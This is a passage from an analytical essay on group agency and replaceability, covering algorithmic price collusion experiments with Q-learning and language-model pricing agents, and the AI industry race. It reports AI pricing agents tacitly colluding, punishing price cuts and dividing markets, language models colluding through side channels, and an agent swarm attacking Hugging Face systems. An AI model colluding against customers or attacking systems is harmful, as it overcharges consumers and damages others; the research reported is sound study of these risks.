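Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that meets a few plausible requirements can always avoid such contradictions. A board can avoid this contradiction by voting only on the two conditions and accepting what follows. The company would then raise the price even though two of its three directors oppose the increase.

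Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that List and Pettit's requirements do not naturally describe how groups reach judgements, so it is less clear how far the proof applies to real boards. Other critics point out that members can vote strategically. Director B could stop the price rise by pretending to believe that drivers would leave. The company's "belief" would then result from B's tactic, and replacing B with a sincere voter would change the price. A group agent can therefore be quite sensitive to the replacement of a member, while a market can be robust to replacement without having any shared aim.

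Pettit's later paper, *Five elements of group agency* (2023), makes the requirements more practical. A group agent must adapt its actions to pursue its goals in different situations. Its members must follow an authorised spokesperson or a voice that the group constructs, such as the result of a vote, and the group must be able to make and keep commitments. The petrol company can do all this, but the independent owners have no one to speak for them.

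Pettit also distinguishes a group agent from people who act together. A cartel, a group of competitors that secretly agree on prices, may have a plan but no spokesperson and no reliable way to keep a promise. It is still a coordinated collective, because a shared plan is enough to make it one.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives an informal definition of an agent that some agent-agnostic processes would meet. Under this definition, an agent can run on several other agents, its hosts, if its boundary with its surroundings cuts across the hosts' own boundaries and it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one host. The petrol company seems to qualify. It includes its managers' pricing decisions but not their private lives, and it keeps trading when one of them falls ill. But one could say much the same of the independent owners'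 market. The definition doesn't cover aims, so it can't distinguish the two towns.

Critch mentions this definition for readers who might find it useful in research, but doesn't use it because treating these processes as agents would cause more confusion than it would resolve. Critch instead recommends looking for control loops that don't belong to any of the people or companies we would normally name when telling the story. This is sensible in the case of the independent owners, because their habit of matching price cuts explains the high price, and calling their market an agent would only lead people to wonder what it wants.

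### Four ways to look for a shared plan

The replacement test changes who takes part but usually leaves the plan in place, because newcomers learn it from their colleagues. A more demanding version replaces members with people who face the same incentives but do not know the plan. If the petrol company hired new pricing managers at the same salaries without telling them what head office intends, they would probably choose different prices. By contrast, new independent owners would have the same costs, customers and rivals as the old ones, so they should return to the old price once they had learned how their rivals react.

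This intervention fails when the plan is built into the incentives. If the company pays a bonus for hitting a target price, its new managers will hit the target without knowing why it exists. The intervention can also make an unplanned outcome look coordinated, because such an outcome can depend on what people expect of one another. A new owner who doesn't know that rivals match price cuts may start a price war that looks like the collapse of a conspiracy.

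Cutting communication should also affect the company more than the independent owners. Its stations could keep charging yesterday's price, but they would struggle to make the same change when wholesale prices rose. The independent owners never spoke to one another, so they would carry on as before. However, a standing instruction to charge 20 cents above wholesale could keep the company's prices aligned for months without further communication. The independent owners also learn each other's prices from roadside signs. Covering the signs would stop them from noticing and matching price cuts, which would disable the control loop as well as any secret signals. If prices then fell, either explanation would fit.

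One can also change the organisation's decision or charter. If the company's board resolves to charge less, all four prices should fall by the next morning, even though costs and customers are the same. The independent owners have no such resolution to pass. The change must not alter incentives, since a legal price cap would lower prices in both towns. An unchanged outcome is also hard to interpret. A company in Critch's Production Web could vote to keep its human managers and then go bankrupt or reverse the vote. It would have had a shared plan, but competition would have determined the result.

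Finally, one can block one route to the outcome and see whether the group finds another, though finding one does not show that its members are coordinating. If the government capped the price of petrol, the company and the independent owners might all start charging for air and car washes, because each wants to make money. Similarly, drugs took different roads to the border after crackdowns in Mexico, but this does not show that the traffickers were working together.

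Independent owners are much less likely to make sacrifices for one another. Suppose one station earns $300 a day, but closing it would raise the other three stations' combined profits by $400 a day. A company that owned all four would gain $100 a day by closing it, while an independent owner would keep it open unless the others offered compensation. A new route that costs one member money and benefits the rest is therefore better evidence of a shared plan than flexibility alone. It isn't conclusive, because people also make sacrifices by mistake or in the hope of a later favour.

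By these standards, Critch's walkers are a coordinated collective as well as an agent-agnostic process, because they share a decision they could change together. Since the categories overlap, someone who finds a shared plan has explained the outcome's robustness without disproving it.

### Why equal prices do not prove an agreement

Courts face this problem in price-fixing cases because antitrust law generally requires an agreement (Lee, 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*). In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy were not enough for an antitrust lawsuit to proceed.

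Equal prices have many innocent explanations. A rise in the wholesale price increases every station's costs at once. Fierce competition also makes prices equal, because nobody can charge more than the cheapest seller. Even sellers that know nothing about one another may choose the same price if they use the same software. In Lee's experiments, AI models set prices for firms in a simulated market, and every firm that used Google's Gemini opened at 3.00 before it had seen any rival's price.

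High prices can also be in each firm's own interest without an agreement. Lee's market has four firms that sell similar products, which cost 1.00 each to supply. If each firm chose its most profitable price in a single round of competition, the price would be 1.33 and each firm would earn about 0.08. A single owner of all four would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 from each. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 in that round. But suppose the others respond by charging the competitive price forever. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Keeping the price high is then at least as profitable as making this cut if

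0.20 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08δ / (1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least about 0.54. Firms that set prices daily value tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so they easily meet this condition. Each has a good reason not to cut its price as long as it expects retaliation, whether or not it has ever spoken to the others. Economists call this tacit collusion.

The calculation doesn't explain how the firms reached 2.05. Retaliation could sustain many other prices, and talking is a good way to settle on one. Courts therefore look for further evidence, such as secret meetings or conduct that would have harmed a firm unless its rivals had agreed to do the same. Such conduct resembles that of the station that closes to benefit the others.

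### Software that learns to punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied pricing programs that use Q-learning. Each program estimates the long-run profit from each price and usually chooses the best, but sometimes tries another at random to learn more. Competing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. According to Lee's summary, they also learned to punish price cuts and then return to the high price. This is a control loop that developed without anyone designing it.

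Some economists suspect that high prices in such experiments often arise because the programs explore too little to learn that undercutting would be profitable. The punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed count against this explanation for their programs, since too little exploration gives no particular reason to expect a program to punish a price cut and then return to a high price. Other programs may charge high prices without punishing anyone, so a useful test is to force a price cut and watch the response.

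Outside the laboratory, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. So one station without the software was enough to keep margins down. The rise could have happened because the owners agreed to adopt the software together, or because the two programs separately learned to respond to each other. Stations chose whether to adopt the software, so pairs in which both did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

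### Language models without a shared plan

Language models don't need the long training period that makes Q-learning impractical for many businesses. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, and did not suggest cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars. Each agent could see both firms' recent prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself, but the agents could communicate with each other only through their prices.

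The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level of 1.47. With one set of instructions, their profits came close to those of a monopolist, who would charge 1.92. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the average price was 1.79. The agents had never been able to talk, so the high prices cannot have depended on talking. But AI agents sometimes use other channels if they have them. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, an AI testing company, in which language models used such channels to collude.

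The agents' notes directly affected prices. When Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices than it had with its own notes. However, neither agent saw the other's notes, so the two had similar plans but not a shared one. An investigator who searched both firms' computers would find documents about avoiding price wars and might reasonably but wrongly suspect a conspiracy.

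The language in such notes is also a poor guide to behaviour. In Lee's experiments, DeepSeek agents mentioned collusion in 34 percent of rounds and Claude agents in 21 percent. Yet markets made up entirely of Claude agents captured 79 percent of the extra profit a monopolist could have made, while DeepSeek markets captured only 24 percent.

Changing the instructions has had mixed results. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, prices were much lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Adding that early profits were better than later ones should have made retaliation less of a threat, but the average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. Lee also describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which agents chose how much to sell. Forbidding collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

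One would expect this if incentives mattered more than any decision to collude. The evidence is limited, however, because a model may not recognise its own pricing as collusion. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it would not. A merchant could therefore take reasonable care and still overcharge customers along with equally careful rivals.

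Language models can also reach high profits by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), they chose quantities of several products instead of prices. As Lee describes the experiment, each firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. Dividing up markets is a classic cartel strategy, but here it is weak evidence of a shared aim, since a firm may also drop a product because it is bad at making it.

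### Replacing one pricing agent with another

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that when a newcomer with the same goal replaces one of the agents, whether high prices survive depends on the newcomer. One might expect them to survive if the agents have no shared plan. The researchers started with two patient agents, which ran on an openly available DeepSeek model and valued next round's profit at 95 percent of this round's. They then varied one of the two, with ten runs for each pair.

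| The second seller | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| The same kind of agent | 22% |
| A smaller language model | 21% |
| An agent told to care only about current profit | 10% |
| An agent that cannot see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |

The Q-learning programs are the closest match to newcomers who have the same incentives but do not share the plan. They were as patient as the language model and had learned to maximise profit, but they had learned by playing against another Q-learning program. When they played against the language model, prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues infer that the programs could not interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation through its prices. Someone who used only this intervention might wrongly conclude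 that the original pair had a secret agreement. The pair had no way to make one and were only responding to each other's prices, in ways that a different kind of program did not.

The gap is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because when prices did not settle, Keppo and colleagues reported the lower of the two sellers' final prices instead of the average. The agent that could not see past prices, like an owner whose rival's sign is covered, could not tell when its rival had undercut it, so it could not retaliate.

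Lee mixed models from four companies in four-firm markets, using each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. Each mixture played 20 times, for 200 rounds. In this table, 0 percent means that firms earned the competitive profit, and 100 percent means that they earned the monopoly profit.

| Models setting prices | Share of extra monopoly profit | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
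|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Profits thus stayed high when DeepSeek replaced half of the Gemini agents, but not when it replaced half of the Claude agents. On average, mixed markets did not differ significantly from uniform ones. The individual differences are suggestive at best, because none remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for making seven comparisons.

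Agents in these markets also punished undercutting much less than Calvano's programs did. After the first 30 rounds, a Gemini agent cut its own price in response to a new undercut only 22 percent of the time, and a Claude agent 18 percent. Inertia seems to have kept prices high more than the threat of retaliation did. A newcomer that kept undercutting could presumably profit in these markets, whereas strong punishment would soon make undercutting unprofitable.

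Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets are especially good examples of an outcome nobody chose. The agents all opened at 3.00 and stayed there, describing this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but the price was so high that most customers bought nothing. By Lee's demand formula, each firm earned about 0.03 a round, less than half of what it would have earned under competition. Each would have earned about six times as much if all four had charged 2.05. A company that owned all four firms, or a competent cartel, would therefore have had good reason to lower the price. A regulator looking only at the high price might have mistaken this failure to coordinate for a conspiracy.

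### Cartels within competitive industries

Many real cases combine a process with a coordinated collective. Suppose five of an industry's eight firms form a cartel and limit their sales, while the other three undercut it slightly and sell as much as they can. Replacing one of the three outsiders with another profit-seeking firm would change little. Replacing a cartel member with a firm that refuses to join would weaken the cartel, and might end it. The industry's high price therefore depends on a shared plan, even though three of the firms that profit from the price aren't part of that plan.

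Firms outside a scheme to keep prices high may profit most from it. In the economic theory of price leadership, firms that hold the price up lose customers to firms that charge slightly less. Lee found this pattern among AI models that had made no agreement. Gemini agents tended to raise prices, but DeepSeek and Claude agents in the same markets earned more. Assuming that the firm with the largest gain had organised the scheme would therefore usually have led to the wrong firm.

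A succession of cartels can be an agent-agnostic process. If the authorities break up one cartel and another forms with different members, the cause may be that the industry has few sellers and easily visible prices. No shared plan connects the cartels, even though the members of each one coordinate. Convictions may then achieve less than bringing in more competitors. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five.

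Those figures overstate the benefit of extra sellers, because Keppo and colleagues measured all of them against the competitive price for two sellers, which was 1.47. The competitive price should also fall as sellers are added. If it falls to 1.33 with four sellers, as in Lee's similar market, the 11 percent increase becomes about 23 percent. Adding a third seller also pushed prices higher in these experiments, since two sellers had raised them by only 22 percent.

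Firms can also coordinate through a common supplier without dealing with one another. Keppo and colleagues discuss the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The case targeted information sharing as a way to coordinate. If many landlords follow one supplier's recommendations, a change to the supplier's formula can change all their rents at once, much as a board's decision changes prices at all of a company's petrol stations. Whether the landlords form a coordinated collective depends on what they understood when they signed up. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning against adopting pricing software with the understanding that competitors will also use it and that it will help stabilise prices.

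In the fourth version of Critch's Production Web story, three of the automated organisations form a cartel. To avoid conflict, they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors for their factories. This agreement is a shared plan that a court could in principle cancel. But each organisation was already expanding as fast as it could beforehand, so without the agreement they would probably keep building factories and start fighting over the land.

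## The AI industry as a test case

Many people who build AI believe that others would do the work if they stopped. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a post about this belief by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the danger but expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first. He asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

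If one company left the AI industry, the industry's direction, towards more powerful AI, might not change. But its speed could change, if the departure delayed a dangerous system by some months, and so could safety, meaning how carefully somebody eventually builds that system. People often give evidence about direction and then draw conclusions about all three.

### The race model

The theory behind the belief is the arms race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity e measures how much teams mind losing, from 0 (they don't care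 who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster).

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

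s = μ / (en),

and teams choose total safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

Replacing one of these teams with a similar one changes nothing. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no unusually careful teams, but one can extend it by replacing some of the five teams with ones that always choose total safety and letting the others adjust.

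| Careful teams among the five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 80% | 75% | 66% | 50% | 23% | 0% |

Replacing one team with a careful one reduces the risk only a little, because the careful team almost never wins and the other four keep racing one another. Later replacements reduce it more. Halving the enmity among the original five teams would reduce the risk to 60 percent, which is lower than replacing two of them would achieve.

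The model reasonably supports the belief, but it assumes that all the original teams are alike and that the race has a single winner. Real AI companies sell similar systems at the same time, and some customers will pay for a safer one. Historical evidence is needed to judge whether a real company is as replaceable as a team in the model.

### The Pentagon changes suppliers

In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model available on the American military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept restrictions. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree. Anthropic refused, and minutes after the deadline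 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that this designation stops the Pentagon and its contractors from using a company's technology in their work with the government. It usually applies to firms with ties to the Chinese government.

OpenAI had a deal for classified work within hours. By May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, 2026). If the outcome being tested is the military's use of advanced AI in classified work, that outcome was robust to losing Anthropic.

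It is harder to say whether the terms changed. OpenAI said that its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. But The Next Web, in *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms*, described the agreements as permitting "lawful operational use", a phrase that deliberately replaced the restrictions Anthropic had insisted on. The two descriptions may be compatible, because a contract can forbid surveillance that is already illegal without letting the company forbid anything else. If that is what OpenAI's contract does, the arrangement lost a limit that did not depend on the law when Anthropic left.

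The switch also took effort. Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that a senior official had admitted competing models "are just behind" for specialised government work, which would complicate an abrupt change. Signing a contract takes less time than making a new model work in a secure system, so the hours between the two deals are a poor measure of how long the military went without an equally good tool. The replacements were ready partly because the break was expected, and the Pentagon had begun looking for substitutes before it happened. OpenAI, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX) already supplied models for unclassified systems and had lifted their ordinary safeguards there, and the dispute made talks about classified work more urgent.

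Critch's holdouts go bankrupt or conform, but Anthropic did neither. The contract was worth up to $200 million, while Axios put the company's annual revenue at $14 billion, and by May The Next Web valued the company at $900 billion. The designation threatened much more of its business than losing the contract did, because it also affected the Pentagon's contractors, and Anthropic fought it in court. A federal court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The pressure came from one powerful customer, and a rich company could survive it, but its survival didn't prevent the outcome.

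If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's limits in February, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, wait, or use weaker models. It could still have run models whose weights anyone can download, since their developers can't withdraw them. A joint refusal would therefore probably have led to better terms or some delay, and the size of the effect depends on how far behind those downloadable models were.

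Google had tried something similar in 2018. Thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and in June Google said it would not renew its contract. Business Insider reported the following year that Palantir, a defence software company, had taken over the work. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025, and in 2026 it was one of the seven companies that signed. The protest succeeded if the outcome in question is whether Google worked on military AI in 2019, but it made little visible difference to whether the Pentagon has AI that analyses drone footage.

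### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board named Mira Murati as interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Shear was an unusual replacement because he had publicly said he wanted AI development to slow down a great deal. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. By November 22 Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

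This looks like a control loop, in which employees and an investor returned the company to its previous course within five days. Some employees had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But it also looks like evidence that Altman mattered, because staff don't usually threaten to follow a manager they consider replaceable.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different outcomes. OpenAI might have collapsed without Altman, but the industry's direction probably depended on him much less. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, most of the same people would have continued the same research there, perhaps after losing some months to the move. The most important question is what OpenAI would have done under Shear, and the episode cannot answer it because he never had time to change anything. It does show that the board could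 not replace Altman with someone so different.

### Researchers who resign in public

Coxon's resignation post had 170 million views by September 14, according to a screenshot in Smith (2026), *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the endorsements from important staff still working at Anthropic were new.

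Three days after the post, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention that began with Coxon and grew with the executives' statements. Coxon may have affected the timing of those statements more than their content. More than 1,100 AI company employees had already signed an open letter about pacing AI in July, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two other reasons for changing his mind: AI progress had accelerated since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

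Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and Anthropic could presumably find someone else to do that, so any influence he had did not come from leaving the job empty. A replacement test applied to his job would probably show that he made little difference, but it would not account for the post he wrote. Hubinger's reply carried weight because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so the episode is evidence for the value of staying as well as of leaving.

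David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and then argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). If a less candid person now does that work, OpenAI's safety reports may become less informative. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, because the reports are much of their evidence. Companies rarely announce who took over a researcher's tasks, or whether anyone did. The studies of German firms and Danish executives could rely on official records, but no similar records exist for AI safety teams.

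These departures were also far from exogenous, since researchers who resign over safety do so when they think their company is becoming more dangerous. If a serious incident follows, the resignation may wrongly seem to have caused it. A company may also improve its controls out of embarrassment, and then seem to do better without its critics.

### Would less careful people take their places?

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to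 ship. He also rejected the argument that each American company must win because only it would use the technology morally. In his view, none of the companies is ready to build such systems safely, and neither is the United States or China.

The strongest reply appeared a month earlier. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) described safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The claim about who would replace them is quite plausible for safety teams. A company that loses its most worried employees will probably fill many of the jobs with less worried ones, if only because the worried candidates have followed Bengio's advice.

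Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 staff would object loudly to a reckless release, but only one in ten of the people it could hire would do the same. Losing one objector would change little, but if all 300 left and the company filled every vacancy, it would have only about 30. Nobody knows whether an AI company has a tipping point like the one in the naming experiments, at about a quarter of the members. If it does, a mass departure of careful staff could remove the only people able to change the company from within.

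However, 300 simultaneous vacancies would slow the company down, particularly if the leavers have rare skills. The comparison also has to include what the leavers do next. Bengio wants them to work on safe AI elsewhere, for instance at LawZero, the non-profit he founded, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. Benton stated the dilemma but left anyway and joined METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies. Leaving need not mean losing access. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access like an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

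So the reply is stronger for some jobs than for others. Someone who checks whether a model is safe to release, and whose likely successor would check less carefully, has a good reason to stay. Someone who makes models more capable has a weaker reason, since a less conscientious successor would have to do enough extra damage in that job to outweigh the benefit of any delay caused by the departure. The reply is weakest for people the company would struggle to replace.

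That last group may be shrinking. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributes the recent acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If so, the substitutes for a departing researcher increasingly include software, which cannot resign as a human replacement could. Kulveit and colleagues argued that strikes lose their force once employers no longer need the strikers, and AI researchers could be among the first workers affected. Staff who think their departure would slow a company would then have more influence now than in a year or two.

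### Chip controls and the pace of Chinese laboratories

American AI companies often say that China would keep developing AI if they stopped. Nobody can remove a country from the race, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, so they test how fast those developers can progress more than what they choose to pursue.

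The industry kept moving in the same direction. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model it released in December 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to meet the first American export limits, and became one of the leading developers of openly available models. In 2026 the best open models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. Chip shortages encouraged Chinese laboratories to use computing power more efficiently, which probably offset part of the shortage.

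Some also rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

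This forecast covers one company, comes from people who may want the rule relaxed, and assumes that the rule works. If it is roughly right, China building powerful AI is robust to the controls, but the timing is not.

The speed of Chinese laboratories affects what American companies can do. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments, since otherwise projects in China will overtake them. Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind and both sides advance at the same rate. If American companies halve their speed, they make six months' progress in a year, and the Chinese laboratories catch up at the end of it. The slowdown has then delayed American progress by six months, the same as the original lead. If chip controls also halve the Chinese speed, the lead stays at six months and the slowdown can continue.

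That calculation assumes that only the chips would change Chinese behaviour, but American behaviour might change it too. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, saw no comparable change of heart in China in September, though Amodei later noted that the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Bengio cited a discouraging precedent from 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control and the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

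### Reasons to think that particular companies matter

Only a few companies can build the most powerful models, and in theory a few large participants can matter far more than many small ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for customers and investment, but argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses make money. A market this small has few equally capable substitutes, at least for the leader.

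Amodei also thinks that individual companies matter, and has built Anthropic's strategy on that belief. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. In his strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. Amodei tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

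Later events offer some support. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). But between the two announcements, a White House accord encouraged such arrangements across the industry, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government. The recruitment story is only an anecdote from someone with an interest in it, though other companies could confirm or deny the mechanism it describes.

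Amodei's position relies on Anthropic being replaceable as a developer of powerful AI but not as an influence on safety. Anthropic would have a good reason to take part if others would build powerful AI at about the same time anyway, so that its participation did little to speed up development, and if others copied its precautions. But Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. The same lead that encourages rivals to adopt precautions may therefore also encourage them to develop capabilities faster. Whether Anthropic has reduced the total risk depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

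Companies also have reasons to describe themselves as replaceable, since doing so deflects blame and makes a law that binds only one company look pointless. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing it, and was preparing to go public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. A company that tells investors it has an advantage nobody can match, and tells critics that a rival would do the same work tomorrow, is exaggerating to at least one group. Customers have a similar incentive, and the Pentagon improved its bargaining position by acting as though it could easily do without Claude, even while someone on its side admitted that the alternatives were behind.

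The claim of replaceability may still be true despite this, but the company's own word is poor evidence for it. It is better to look at what happened when a similar company held back.

### Changing several companies at once

Calls for a coordinated slowdown assume that changing one company's behaviour would achieve little, but that changing several companies' behaviour together would achieve a lot. The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Anthropic would take the first step alone, by admitting outside evaluators. The second would require companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and the third an agreement with authoritarian governments. In November he outlined legislation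 with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Berkowitz recorded how quickly rivals backed the essay after it appeared at 10 a.m. on September 12. Elon Musk endorsed it an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. Such quick agreement would be almost impossible in an industry of hundreds of firms. If each company had an independent 80 percent chance of keeping a promise to slow down, four companies would all keep it 41 percent of the time, and forty would all keep it about once in 7,500 attempts.

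Endorsing an essay requires very little, however. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the proposal was an attempt to write regulation in their own favour. The dare is a reasonable test of sincerity but a poor test of the proposal. In the race model, a team that wants everyone to take full precautions still does better by cutting its own precautions when the others won't stop, so a company could sincerely support a joint slowdown and refuse to go first. Five careful teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 would each be tempted to cheat for the same reason, so the zero in the table's last column requires either an enforceable agreement or teams that don't want to cheat.

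American law currently makes such an agreement risky. Benton warned that companies that jointly restrained themselves could face antitrust liability, and Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination will need government support. A court looking for a shared plan to limit what companies produce would find one here, whatever its purpose. The agreement would deliberately turn part of a competitive industry into a coordinated collective.

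An agreement would also need someone to check that companies were complying. Those checks could reveal how capable each company is, and Armstrong and colleagues concluded that sharing such information usually makes a race more dangerous. In their model, when capability counts for more (μ = 5) and there are five teams at full enmity, all of them take full precautions if nobody knows any team's capability. If everybody knows everybody's, the chance of disaster is 39 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. However, secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

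Benton wants companies to tell the public more about how quickly their models are improving, because voters won't demand restraint if they can't see what is happening. That may be right about voters, but each company would also learn from these disclosures how close its rivals are. Evaluators inside the companies could avoid some of this conflict by reporting publicly on safety and keeping capability details confidential, provided the public trusts them to say when a company has broken the agreement.
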